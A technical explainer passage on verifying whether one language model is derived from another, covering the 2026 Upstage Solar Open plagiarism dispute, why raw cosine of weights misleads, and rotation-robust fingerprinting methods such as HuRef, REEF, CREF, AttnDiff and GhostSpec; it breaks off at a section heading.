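In January 2026, a cosine close to 1 between two apparently unrelated models led to a public dispute in South Korea. On 30 December, the startup Upstage had presented Solar Open 100B, a 100-billion-parameter language model, as part of a government project to develop domestic AI models. The project excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

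As evidence, Ko compared the two models' normalisation weights. At several points in a language model, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by its own learned weight. Both models have a hidden size of 4,096, so each step has 4,096 weights. Anyone can read them from the published files and compare them without running the models. Ko reported a cosine of 96.8 percent in some parts of the models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. His firm's later reanalysis, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives the original figure as 0.99.

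If normalisation weights were like random directions, a cosine of 0.968 would be 62 standard deviations above zero, and copying would be the obvious explanation. The accusation was serious for Upstage because the government was about to decide which of five teams would stay in the project.

Upstage held a public verification session the next day. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 watched the livestream at once, DigitalToday reported. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and loss curves, which track the model's prediction error. KoreaTechDesk reported that the error started high and gradually fell, as expected for a model that started from random weights.

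Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion, arguing that normalisation weights look alike in most language models, just as two English dictionaries have similar contents. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Upstage repeated the comparison using the Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each vector's average, and found that the patterns did not match.

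By 3 January Ko had apologised for not checking the claim more rigorously before publishing it. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reported that he accepted that the cosine of these weights alone could not show that the models shared weights. On 15 January the science ministry announced that Upstage would advance to the next stage. In the briefing printed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that it had examined the technical reports of every team except Naver Cloud and found that those teams met the requirement to train their own weights. Experts had criticised how Upstage credited its references, but considered this an ethical shortcoming rather than a reason to fail the model. Upstage advanced again in August, according to Asia Business Daily (2026).

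### Why the cosine was so high

Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and remain mostly positive during training. If a vector's entries are all positive and nearly equal, it points in nearly the same direction as (1, 1, …, 1), so two such vectors are nearly parallel.

For example, take

$$a = (1.1,\ 0.9,\ 1.1,\ 0.9), \qquad b = (1.1,\ 1.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.9).$$

The products of corresponding entries are 1.21, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.81, which add up to 4.00. Both vectors have a squared length of 4.04, so their cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.990. Now subtract each vector's average entry, which is 1:

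$$a' = (0.1,\ -0.1,\ 0.1,\ -0.1), \qquad b' = (0.1,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.1).$$

The products are now 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01. They add up to 0, so the patterns are unrelated even though the original cosine was 0.990. The vector (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) has the opposite pattern to $a$, yet its cosine with $a$ is still 0.980. After subtracting the average, the cosine is −1.

Subtracting each vector's average entry is called mean-centring, and the cosine of two mean-centred vectors is their Pearson correlation, $r$. If the entries of both vectors have a standard deviation equal to a fraction $q$ of their average, the raw cosine is

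$$\cos\theta = \frac{1 + r q^2}{1 + q^2}.$$

When $q$ is small, $r$ hardly affects the raw cosine. In the example, $q$ is 0.1, and reversing the pattern from $r = 1$ to $r = -1$ lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.980. A raw cosine of 0.95 between unrelated patterns corresponds to entries that vary by about 23 percent around their average. The raw cosine mostly measures how tightly the weights cluster around one value.

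### The reanalysis

Sionic AI later repeated its comparison with controls. It compared the normalisation weights of each of 47 layers in Solar Open with those of each of 47 layers in GLM-4.5-Air. If Solar Open were a derivative, its layer 10 should be much more similar to layer 10 of GLM-4.5-Air than to layer 30. Matched layers had an average cosine of 0.950 and mismatched layers 0.940. After mean-centring, the averages were 0.013 and 0.011. Both are within one standard deviation of zero, using the standard deviation of the cosine for a single pair of random vectors of this size.

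The firm also compared the two models with INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, an apparently unrelated model that Microsoft developed independently. All four models have a hidden size of 4,096.

| Pair | Raw cosine | After mean-centring |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Solar Open | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
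| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The Phi comparison would have exposed the error even without mean-centring, because Phi, which nobody had accused of copying, had a higher raw cosine with GLM-4.5-Air than Solar Open did. A threshold of 0.2 would have classified all four models as related.

INTELLECT-3's score of 1.00 could have been uninformative if its developer had left the normalisation weights untouched during fine-tuning, so Sionic AI checked whether they had changed. Fine-tuning had altered more than 90 percent of the values in the earliest layers, though by only about 0.0005 on average, and about 0.1 percent of the values in the deepest layers. Mean-centring thus removed the apparent relationship between Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air without hiding a real relationship that had survived further training.

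Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The main text says that the raw cosines of matched layers range from 0.94 to 0.99, with 0.99 at layer 27, but an appendix reports a mean of 0.950 and a standard deviation of only 0.0012. A single layer at 0.99 would make the standard deviation several times larger. The centred correlations are also too small to explain the gap of 0.01 between matched and mismatched layers, because they contribute less than 0.001 to the raw cosine. These problems make the exact averages doubtful, but they matter less for the main conclusion, which depends on the much larger difference between correlations of about 0.01 and 1.00.

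### What the weights could and couldn't settle

The reanalysis removed the original evidence that Solar Open was a derivative, but it didn't prove that Upstage had trained the model from scratch. Sionic AI itself concluded that normalisation weights alone aren't enough to tell whether a model is a derivative. Someone who wanted to hide a copy could reorder the entries of its normalisation weights or train new ones. The stronger evidence for Upstage was its record of training from random weights, although Upstage had produced that record itself.

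Kim also made a weaker argument at the session. He said that the disputed weights were only about 0.0004 percent of the model and that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models. The percentage is about right, since two normalisation steps in each of 48 layers, with 4,096 weights per step, come to about 393,000 of 100 billion parameters. But misleading scores from one small part don't show that the rest is different. A small part can still be useful evidence, since the same kind of weights gave a correct match for INTELLECT-3 after mean-centring.

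Comparing the distribution of values wouldn't have settled the question either. In a follow-up post, Ko said that the two models' token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer) had almost the same distribution, but he attributed this to similar architectures and training code. A distribution shows how often each value occurs, but not where. In the example above, $a$ and $b$ have unrelated patterns even though they contain the same four numbers.

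Upstage also pointed to Solar Open's tokeniser. DigitalToday reported that only about 80,000 of its 196,000 vocabulary entries, or 41 percent, also appear in GLM-4.5-Air's vocabulary of about 150,000. Kim said that tokenisers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70 percent. The low overlap makes it less likely that Solar Open is a lightly fine-tuned copy, but a developer can replace a model's tokeniser and keep most of its other weights.

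A few days later, a similarly high cosine did turn out to reflect copying. Outside developers compared the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's entry, the component that turns images into numbers for the language model, with one from Alibaba's Qwen models. Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (2026) reports a cosine of 99.51 percent. The Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after mean-centring, was 98.98 percent, so a shared offset couldn't explain the high score. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) reports that Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder and weights. The ministry eliminated Naver's team from the project for using them.

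### Offsets in activation directions

A refusal direction has some protection against this error, because any offset common to the harmful and harmless prompts cancels. The results for the 28 unrelated pairs also suggest that little shared offset remains. A verifier who compared average hidden states on a single group of prompts would lack that protection.

Mean-centring a vector, which subtracts its average entry from every entry, removes only the part that points along (1, 1, …, 1). If unrelated models shared some other pattern, such as large values in the same few entries, mean-centring would leave most of it in place. Scoring several unrelated models with the same hidden size against each other would show whether the baseline is high, whatever the cause. CKA doesn't compare entries position by position, but it can also give unrelated models high scores, so it needs the same kind of control.

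## Comparing models whose internal coordinates do not match

Directions from unrelated models have a cosine near zero, but directions from two copies of the same model can too if their coordinates are ordered differently. Swapping two entries in the toy model lowered the cosine only to 0.89, but a swap can lower it to 0 for other directions.

### Reordering and rotating the hidden state

An example network has a hidden state with two entries, and its output is three times the first entry plus the second. Its hidden states average (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so its average outputs are 10 and 4. The difference in means is (2, 0), so the activation direction is (1, 0).

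We now swap the two entries of every hidden state, and the output weights to match, so that the output is the first entry plus three times the second. The averages become (1, 3) and (1, 1), and the outputs are still 10 and 4. But the direction is now (0, 1), and its cosine with the old one is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

Swapping is a simple case of a more general symmetry. Write the hidden state as a row of numbers $h$, and let $W$ be the matrix by which the next layer multiplies it. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which means that $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix. If $hQ$ replaces $h$ and $Q^\top W$ replaces $W$, then

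$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = h(QQ^\top)W = hW,$$

and the next layer computes exactly what it did before. Orthogonal matrices include every reordering of the entries and every rotation. Rotating the small network's hidden states by 45 degrees would give a cosine of 0.71 between the old and new directions, and rotating them by 90 degrees would give 0.

Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that any invertible matrix would work in place of $Q$ in a simple network, but language models allow less freedom. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it received, so all the layers have to use the same $Q$. Normalisation also limits the choice of $Q$. It rescales the hidden state to a standard size, which still works after a rotation because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, but not after some entries have been stretched. The learned normalisation weights interfere with a rotation, but an engineer can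 multiply them into the next matrix first. Inside each layer, the feed-forward part applies a nonlinear function to every entry of a longer, intermediate list. These entries can be reordered without changing the output, but they generally can't be rotated.

Averaging and subtracting are linear, so when every hidden state $h$ becomes $hQ$, the refusal direction $\hat r$ becomes $\hat r Q$. The same applies to Xu and Sheng's average over layers, because the layers share one $Q$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the old and new fingerprints is distributed like the cosine between two random directions, with a standard deviation of 0.016. A perfect copy would then score like an unrelated model. Reordering the coordinates has nearly the same effect, except that it preserves any component along (1, 1, …, 1).

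A high cosine is still good evidence that one model descends from another, since coordinates rarely match by accident. But a low cosine doesn't show that the models are unrelated unless the verifier has some other reason to think a derivative would have kept the source model's coordinates, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Quantised models that rotate their hidden states

Some engineers rotate models for reasons other than hiding their origin. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates them so that they can run entirely in 4-bit numbers. Hidden states often contain outliers, a few very large entries that make this difficult. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, and if those must span a range wide enough to include an outlier, most ordinary entries round to the same value.

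QuaRot spreads each outlier over all the entries. It multiplies the hidden state by a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. The two-dimensional Hadamard matrix is

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns (10, 0) into (7.1, 7.1). With 4,096 entries, a hidden state with 64 in one position and zeros elsewhere would become a list of 1s and −1s. The method builds this rotation into the weights, so that the outputs would not change in exact arithmetic, and only then rounds the numbers. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters kept 99 percent of its accuracy on tasks given without examples.

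SpinQuant, also from 2024, is a similar method to QuaRot that uses learned rotations. *HadaCore* (2024) presents a faster way to compute Hadamard transforms on graphics chips.

An honest provider might therefore serve a rotated copy of the released model. If a verifier compared that copy's refusal direction with the developer's, the cosine would typically be within a few hundredths of zero, and the verifier might wrongly accuse the provider of running a different model. The provider could prevent this by disclosing the rotation $Q$, so that the verifier could multiply the developer's direction by $Q$ before comparing.

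Before the rounding step, a rotated copy has different weights from the released model but computes the same function. Its hash therefore differs from the released model's, although a customer could reasonably call them the same model.

### Products of weights in which reorderings cancel

If the verifier doesn't know $Q$, comparing single directions can't distinguish a rotated copy from an unrelated model, because any vector of length 1 can be rotated into any other. But the angle between two vectors from the same model stays the same when both rotate together. Fingerprints that still work after a rotation use relations of this kind, comparing those within one model to those within the other.

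*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains an example of each approach. Its simpler score, PCS, joins all of a model's weights into one vector and takes the cosine between that vector and another model's. Ten derivatives of LLaMA-7B scored at least 0.995 against it, and four independently trained models scored at most 0.015. For random vectors with 7 billion entries, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.000012, so even 0.015 is more than a thousand standard deviations above zero. A small shared offset, for instance from normalisation weights that are all positive, could produce such scores, but the gap between 0.015 and 0.995 is still wide enough to distinguish the derivatives from the independently trained models.

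The researchers also tested whether a derivative's weights could diverge from its source's while the model remained useful. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an added penalty on the PCS, and as the score fell, the model's answers deteriorated to random guessing. This result applies to gradual changes during training. The researchers note that reordering a model's weights can lower the PCS without hurting performance.

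Their second score, ICS, avoids this problem by multiplying weight matrices together so that reorderings cancel. Let $\hat X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $K$ chosen tokens, containing its embedding. In a layer's attention step, the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes from them. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two matrices of the feed-forward step. The three products are

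$$M_a = \hat X W_Q W_K^\top \hat X^\top, \qquad M_b = \hat X W_V W_O \hat X^\top, \qquad M_f = \hat X W_1 W_2 \hat X^\top.$$

Suppose a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the hidden state. Then $\hat X$ becomes $\hat X P$, $W_Q$ becomes $P^\top W_Q$ and $W_K$ becomes $P^\top W_K$, so the first product becomes

$$(\hat X P)(P^\top W_Q)(W_K^\top P)(P^\top \hat X^\top) = \hat X W_Q W_K^\top \hat X^\top.$$

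Each $P$ is multiplied by its own transpose and cancels. Reorderings inside the attention and feed-forward steps cancel in the same way, between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$ or between $W_1$ and $W_2$. The products are $K \times K$ whatever the model's size, and each entry corresponds to a pair of tokens. For example, an entry of $M_a$ indicates how strongly one token would attend to another if their embeddings went directly into that layer.

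ICS is the cosine between two models' products, taken from the last two layers. Zeng and colleagues chose the least frequent tokens in a large standard text collection because later training changes their embeddings least. Among 28 independently trained models, from 774 million to 180 billion parameters, the average ICS was 0.0038. When they compared 51 derivatives with 18 possible source models, the right source had the highest ICS every time.

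Their list of weight rearrangements omits rotations of the whole hidden state, although they describe it as covering every rearrangement that leaves the architecture and output unchanged. *QuaRot* shows that such rotations are possible. These rotations also leave the three products unchanged, because the cancellation requires only that $PP^\top$ be the identity. However, the products leave out the normalisation weights. If the maker of a rotated copy has multiplied these weights into the neighbouring matrices, the verifier should do the same to the source model before comparing.

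HuRef also has a version for developers who keep their weights private. It converts the products into a picture of a dog, and related models produce similar-looking dogs. The developer publishes the picture with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the model's weights. People who compared such pictures were right 94.7 percent of the time. The developer can also prove the ICS between the private model and an open one, which measures similarity numerically rather than by eye. Xu and Sheng note that HuRef's proof must cover the entire calculation of the picture, and they expect proofs for their own shorter procedure to be more compact.

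### Comparing relations among prompts

Hidden states, like weights, contain relations that survive a rotation, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *REEF*. They began with a classifier trained to tell truthful answers from false ones using the hidden states at layer 18 of Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy was about 80 percent on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, but about 50 percent, no better than chance, on unrelated models such as Mistral. The classifier therefore worked as a fingerprint, but it had the same weakness as an activation direction, because it needed exactly 4,096 entries in a fixed order. It could not be applied to pruned versions of Llama-2-7B with 2,048 or 2,560 entries.

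They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues had proposed in 2019 for comparing neural networks. The verifier runs both models on the same $n$ prompts and collects the hidden states in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt. The verifier then subtracts each column's average over the prompts from every entry in that column. Unlike the mean-centring in the Solar Open dispute, this subtracts a different number from each entry of a hidden state.

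From each matrix, the verifier computes a table of relations among the prompts:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top.$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is the sum of the products of the hidden states for prompts $i$ and $j$. It is positive if the model moves away from its average in similar directions on both prompts, and negative if it moves in opposite directions. Both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, even if one model has a larger hidden size than the other. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, as *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) explains:

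$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ stands for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second form gives the same number but avoids building the $n \times n$ tables.

If one model's hidden states rotate, $X$ becomes $XQ$ and its table becomes

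$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top = K.$$

The rotation cancels out before the comparison begins. Multiplying all the hidden states by the same number also has no effect, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares representations across 14 models, cites these two properties as its reason for using CKA on models with different hidden sizes.

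Three prompts, A, B and C, are enough for an example. Suppose the first model's hidden states, after subtracting the averages, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Its table is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its squared entries add up to 10. Rotating the hidden states by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Every hidden state is now perpendicular to its old version, but multiplying the new ones together gives the same table.

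If another model's hidden state has only one entry, with the values 1, 1 and −2 on the three inputs, the squared entries of its table add up to 36. The products of the table's entries with the matching entries of $K$ add up to 18, so the CKA is 18/(√10 × 6), or about 0.95.

| Model | A | B | C | CKA with the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| First model, rotated by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
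| One entry, C far from A and B | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.95 |
| One entry, C halfway between A and B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.32 |

The first model places C further from A and B than they are from each other. The third-row model also sets C apart, and it scores 0.95 even though it gives A and B the same value. Two models can therefore have a high CKA because they share one large contrast among the prompts. Reversing the signs in the third row, to −1, −1 and 2, would leave the score unchanged, because only products enter the table.

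In the original experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the source model and 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over layers, the score was 0.9585 for models derived from Llama-2-7B and 0.2361 for unrelated models. At layer 18 alone the averages were 0.9973 and 0.2223, so they used only that layer in later experiments. A version of CKA that replaces the products in the table with a nonlinear measure of closeness gave similar results. Later tests on other models gave unrelated pairs much higher scores, so choosing a threshold may be harder than the wide gap at layer 18 suggests.

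### Responses along concept directions

CKA on raw hidden states uses everything that varies between the prompts. CREF, which Tang, Wu and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026, keeps only a model's responses along a small number of activation directions. Tang and colleagues describe using ten sets of 200 prompts, one for each concept. CREF computes a direction for each concept inside each model and records the model's responses along those directions.

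A response is the product of a hidden state and a direction, and it survives a rotation as long as the verifier recomputes the direction in the rotated model:

$$(hQ)\cdot(\hat c\,Q) = hQQ^\top \hat c^\top = h \cdot \hat c.$$

In the two-entry network, the average harmful hidden state was (3, 1) and the direction was (1, 0), so the response was 3. After the swap, these become (1, 3) and (0, 1), and the response is still 3. A refusal direction can therefore be used to measure hidden states within each model, even when comparing the directions themselves between models is useless.

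Tang and colleagues report that a CREF fingerprint takes up 0.0076 MiB, or about 8,000 bytes. That is the size of 2,000 four-byte numbers, such as the responses to 200 prompts along ten directions.

CREF compares these responses using linear CKA, but a stricter measure should also be possible. Each concept is the same in both models, so a verifier could compare the responses entry by entry. If the rows of the fingerprint are prompts and the columns are concepts, CKA would also ignore any rotation or reordering of the concepts. An otherwise identical model whose responses to two concepts were swapped would get a perfect score, even though the comparison doesn't need to ignore that difference to handle mismatched hidden coordinates.

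### Changes in attention

*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its fingerprint on attention weights, which specify how much each token draws on each earlier one. The rows and columns of an attention matrix stand for tokens, not entries of the hidden state. Rotations cancel when these weights are calculated, as they did in $M_a$, so a rotated model has the same attention matrices as the original.

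The probe set has 60 pairs of prompts, ten from each of six areas, including mathematics, medicine and safety. The prompts in a pair differ by one word that reverses the meaning, as in "parallel lines never intersect" and "always intersect". Each layer has several heads, which compute attention in parallel. For every head in every layer, the verifier subtracts the first prompt's attention matrix from the second's.

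The next step reduces each difference to its three largest singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so three values per head give 3,072 numbers per pair. The verifier collects them in a matrix with one row per pair and compares two models' matrices using CKA, which also works when the models have different numbers of layers or heads.

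The subtraction helps distinguish derivatives from unrelated models because it removes attention patterns that many models share, leaving only what changes when one word is changed. With ordinary attention matrices, unrelated models scored about 0.4, and one heavily retrained derivative scored only 0.29. With differences, the unrelated models scored below 0.23 and the derivative scored 0.99. The procedure takes 120 passes through each model, or about five minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on a single high-end graphics card.

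AttnDiff separated 36 derivatives from 33 unrelated models about as well as REEF did. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, was 0.988 for AttnDiff and 0.987 for REEF. With only 69 models, this difference is too small to show which is better.

### Fingerprints that need no prompts

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses singular values, but takes them directly from the weights. Its method, GhostSpec, multiplies the same attention matrices as ICS to get $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ for every layer. Because GhostSpec leaves out the token embeddings, reordering or rotating the hidden state changes these products but not their singular values, which are all that GhostSpec keeps.

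GhostSpec can also compare models of different depths. If someone has deleted or added layers, layer 20 of the suspect may correspond to layer 24 of the source. The method measures the distance between each layer of one model and each layer of the other, then finds the best matching that keeps the layers in order, with a penalty for each skipped layer.

On a reordered copy of Llama-2-7B, PCS fell to 0.386. The GhostSpec score that compares the general trend of the singular values over the layers was 1.000, and the one that compares them layer by layer was 0.976. The layer-by-layer score is below 1 even for identical singular values, which the copy and its source have, because its formula converts a distance of zero into a similarity of 0.976.

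AWM, a 2026 method by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. According to Tang and colleagues, it first matches the coordinates of one model to those of the other, then compares the aligned weights. A verifier could in principle treat refusal directions the same way, by estimating $Q$ from the hidden states and undoing it. However, a very flexible alignment can make dissimilar models look similar. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, so the verifier would have to estimate it on one set of prompts and test it on another.

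### The reordering test

Tang and colleagues tested five existing methods on reordered copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in October 2026. They reordered the intermediate entries of the feed-forward steps, the entries inside the attention steps, the hidden state itself, and finally all three together. They repeated each test with three different random orders. These are the average scores between Llama-3.1-8B and its reordered copies:

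| Method | Feed-forward | Attention | Hidden state | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.372 | 0.775 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| ICS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CREF | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AttnDiff | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

PCS fell to 0.04 even though the copies were functionally the same model. Scores from the other four methods hardly changed. Reordering only one kind of step lowers PCS less because the remaining weights still line up. Reordering the hidden state rearranges almost all the weights, since nearly every weight matrix in Llama reads from or writes to it.

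Qwen2.5-7B gave a less regular result. Reordering its hidden state lowered PCS only to 0.47, and lowering it to 0.09 took all three reorderings. A large part of this model's weight vector must therefore be outside the reordered dimension. The most likely candidates are the biases in its attention steps, which are constants the model adds after multiplying by a weight matrix.

The algebra already guarantees high scores, so these results show only that the methods' code works and that rounding in a 16-bit format lowers them by at most a few thousandths. The researchers did not test rotations, although the same algebra applies. It is harder to say how well the methods work when a model has been both reordered and substantially retrained, since a verifier can no longer expect an exact match.

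The test did not include Xu and Sheng's fingerprint, but its results are predictable. Reordering inside the attention or feed-forward steps would leave the refusal direction unchanged because it doesn't affect the hidden states between layers, but reordering the hidden state itself would lower the cosine to about zero.

### What each method needs

All of these methods require white-box access. PCS, ICS, GhostSpec and AWM need only the weights file, so the verifier never has to run the model. This makes them convenient for models that anyone can download. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff need the model's internal activity on a set of prompts, so the verifier has to run the model or persuade the provider to record the activity. This lets the verifier check the model that is actually running.

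The methods also differ in how much the two models must have in common. PCS needs weight matrices of the same shape, and Tang and colleagues could not apply it to models quantised with the common GPTQ method, which stores weights in an incompatible form. ICS works on models of different sizes, but their vocabularies must share the chosen tokens. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff work on models with different hidden sizes, as long as both receive the same prompts in the same order. REEF users must also choose which layers to compare, and layer 18 may be in the middle of one model and near the end of another.

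Storage matters to anyone who keeps reference fingerprints for many models. Tang and colleagues calculated the following sizes, except the refusal direction's, which is its number of entries multiplied by four bytes. One MiB is about a million bytes.

| Method | What it reads | Same hidden size needed? | Llama-2-7B (MiB) | Kimi K2, about 1 trillion parameters (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | hidden states | yes | 0.016 | 0.027 |
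| PCS | weights | yes | 26,703 | 3,978,749 |
| ICS | weights | no | 384 | 384 |
| REEF | hidden states | no | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| CREF | hidden states | no | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| AttnDiff | attention weights | no | 0.70 | 2.7 |

A PCS fingerprint is the whole model, so it takes up nearly four terabytes for Kimi K2. ICS always stores six tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, three for each of two layers. REEF stores 200 hidden states, so its fingerprint grows only with the hidden size. A fingerprint that is robust to rotation does not have to be larger, since CREF's is about half the size of a single refusal direction from Llama-2-7B. However, CREF requires 2,000 prompts, 200 for each of ten concepts, while 500 sufficed for a refusal direction.

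## Why independently trained models can score as relatives

The refusal directions of unrelated models have a cosine near zero because each training run assigns coordinates arbitrarily. CKA does not depend on the coordinates, so a rotated copy still scores high, but this also removes the main reason unrelated models score low. If two models trained separately on similar text arrange prompts in similar ways, they get a high CKA score even though neither contains any of the other's weights.

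In October 2026, Tang and colleagues argued that this undermines REEF, CREF and AttnDiff, which all use CKA. A high score is evidence of descent only if CKA measures similarity accurately and unrelated models are dissimilar. They found that both conditions can fail and proposed TrFP, a fingerprint that doesn't use CKA.

### High scores from random data

In a test of CKA itself, two independent sets of random numbers scored 0.976, although unconnected data should score close to 0. Each set was the size of one model's hidden states for 200 prompts, with 8,192 entries per prompt.

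Independently trained models can score as relatives because the two tables that CKA compares both have their largest values on the diagonal. Suppose each hidden state has $d$ entries, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry $K_{ii}$ is the dot product of a prompt's hidden state with itself. This is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is close to $d$. An off-diagonal entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of two different prompts' hidden states. This is a sum of $d$ products that each average 0, so it also averages 0 and has a typical size of $\sqrt d$. With $d = 8{,}192$, diagonal entries are about 8,192, while off-diagonal entries are typically about 90 in size.

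When CKA multiplies the tables entry by entry, the diagonal contributes about $nd^2$ and the other products roughly cancel. The squared entries of each table add up to about $nd^2 + n(n-1)d$. Ignoring the centring step, which hardly matters here, this gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n(n-1)d} = \frac{d}{d+n-1}.$$

For 200 prompts and 8,192 entries, the result is 8,192/8,391, or 0.976, the value Tang and colleagues observed. Adding prompts reduces the bias, but lowering the score to 0.05 would take about 156,000 prompts.

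Removing the diagonal is much cheaper. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the tables before centring, with their diagonals set to zero. Write $\tilde k_i$ and $\tilde l_i$ for the sums of their $i$th rows, and $\tilde k$ and $\tilde l$ for the sums of all their entries. The corrected measure of agreement is

$$U(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} + \frac{\tilde k\,\tilde l}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i \tilde k_i\,\tilde l_i\right].$$

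The second and third terms do the centring. Dividing $U(K,L)$ by $\sqrt{U(K,K)\,U(L,L)}$ gives debiased CKA, which was only 0.001 for the same random data. The correction needs no extra prompts or passes through the model.

The bias is much smaller for real models than for random data. In the original REEF experiments, unrelated models averaged 0.22 at layer 18 with 200 prompts, while random data with 4,096 entries would score about 0.95. This is probably because real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so they behave as if they had far fewer entries. If they varied equally along 20 directions, for example, the formula would give 20/219, or 0.09.

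Tang and colleagues also measured the correction's effect on REEF directly, using the base and instruct versions of seven models. (An instruct version is a base model that the developer has trained further to follow instructions.) The average score for unrelated pairs fell only from 0.718 to 0.646, so the bias is worth correcting but explains little of the high scores.

### Similar models without shared weights

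Some similarity between models remains after the correction. Tang and colleagues ran 200 TruthfulQA prompts through seven pretrained models, none of which descends from another: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. They then compared the last token's hidden states across models. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69.

They then replaced all the weights with random ones and repeated the comparison. The average fell to 0.46, and most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54. Training therefore makes models more alike, as one would expect from *Convergence Without Understanding* and other work on the convergence of representations. But the average with random weights was still two-thirds of the trained models' average. Even a random network gives similar hidden states to prompts that share words or have similar lengths, and every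 model received the same prompts.

"Unrelated" here means only that the models share no weights. The highest score, 0.798, was between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which come from the same developer and probably shared much of their training data. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored nearly as high, at 0.774.

*TokenPrint* (2026), which uses a different kind of fingerprint based on the overlap between lists of tokens, offers evidence that shared data can matter more than shared weights. The category of model pairs with the highest average similarity contained no pairs with shared weights. Pythia models of different sizes, trained on identical data, scored up to 0.51, while unrelated models averaged 0.22. The Pythia scores hardly changed when the two models in a pair had trained on separate streams of text in different orders, so the kind of text may matter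 more than the exact documents.

High scores for unrelated models are a problem because related models don't always score higher. In the REEF test, related pairs averaged 0.801 after the correction and unrelated pairs averaged 0.646, but the two groups overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B's base model scored 0.674 with its own instruct version and 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B base model, so any threshold low enough to accept the first pair would also accept the second.

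### The choice of reference model and prompts

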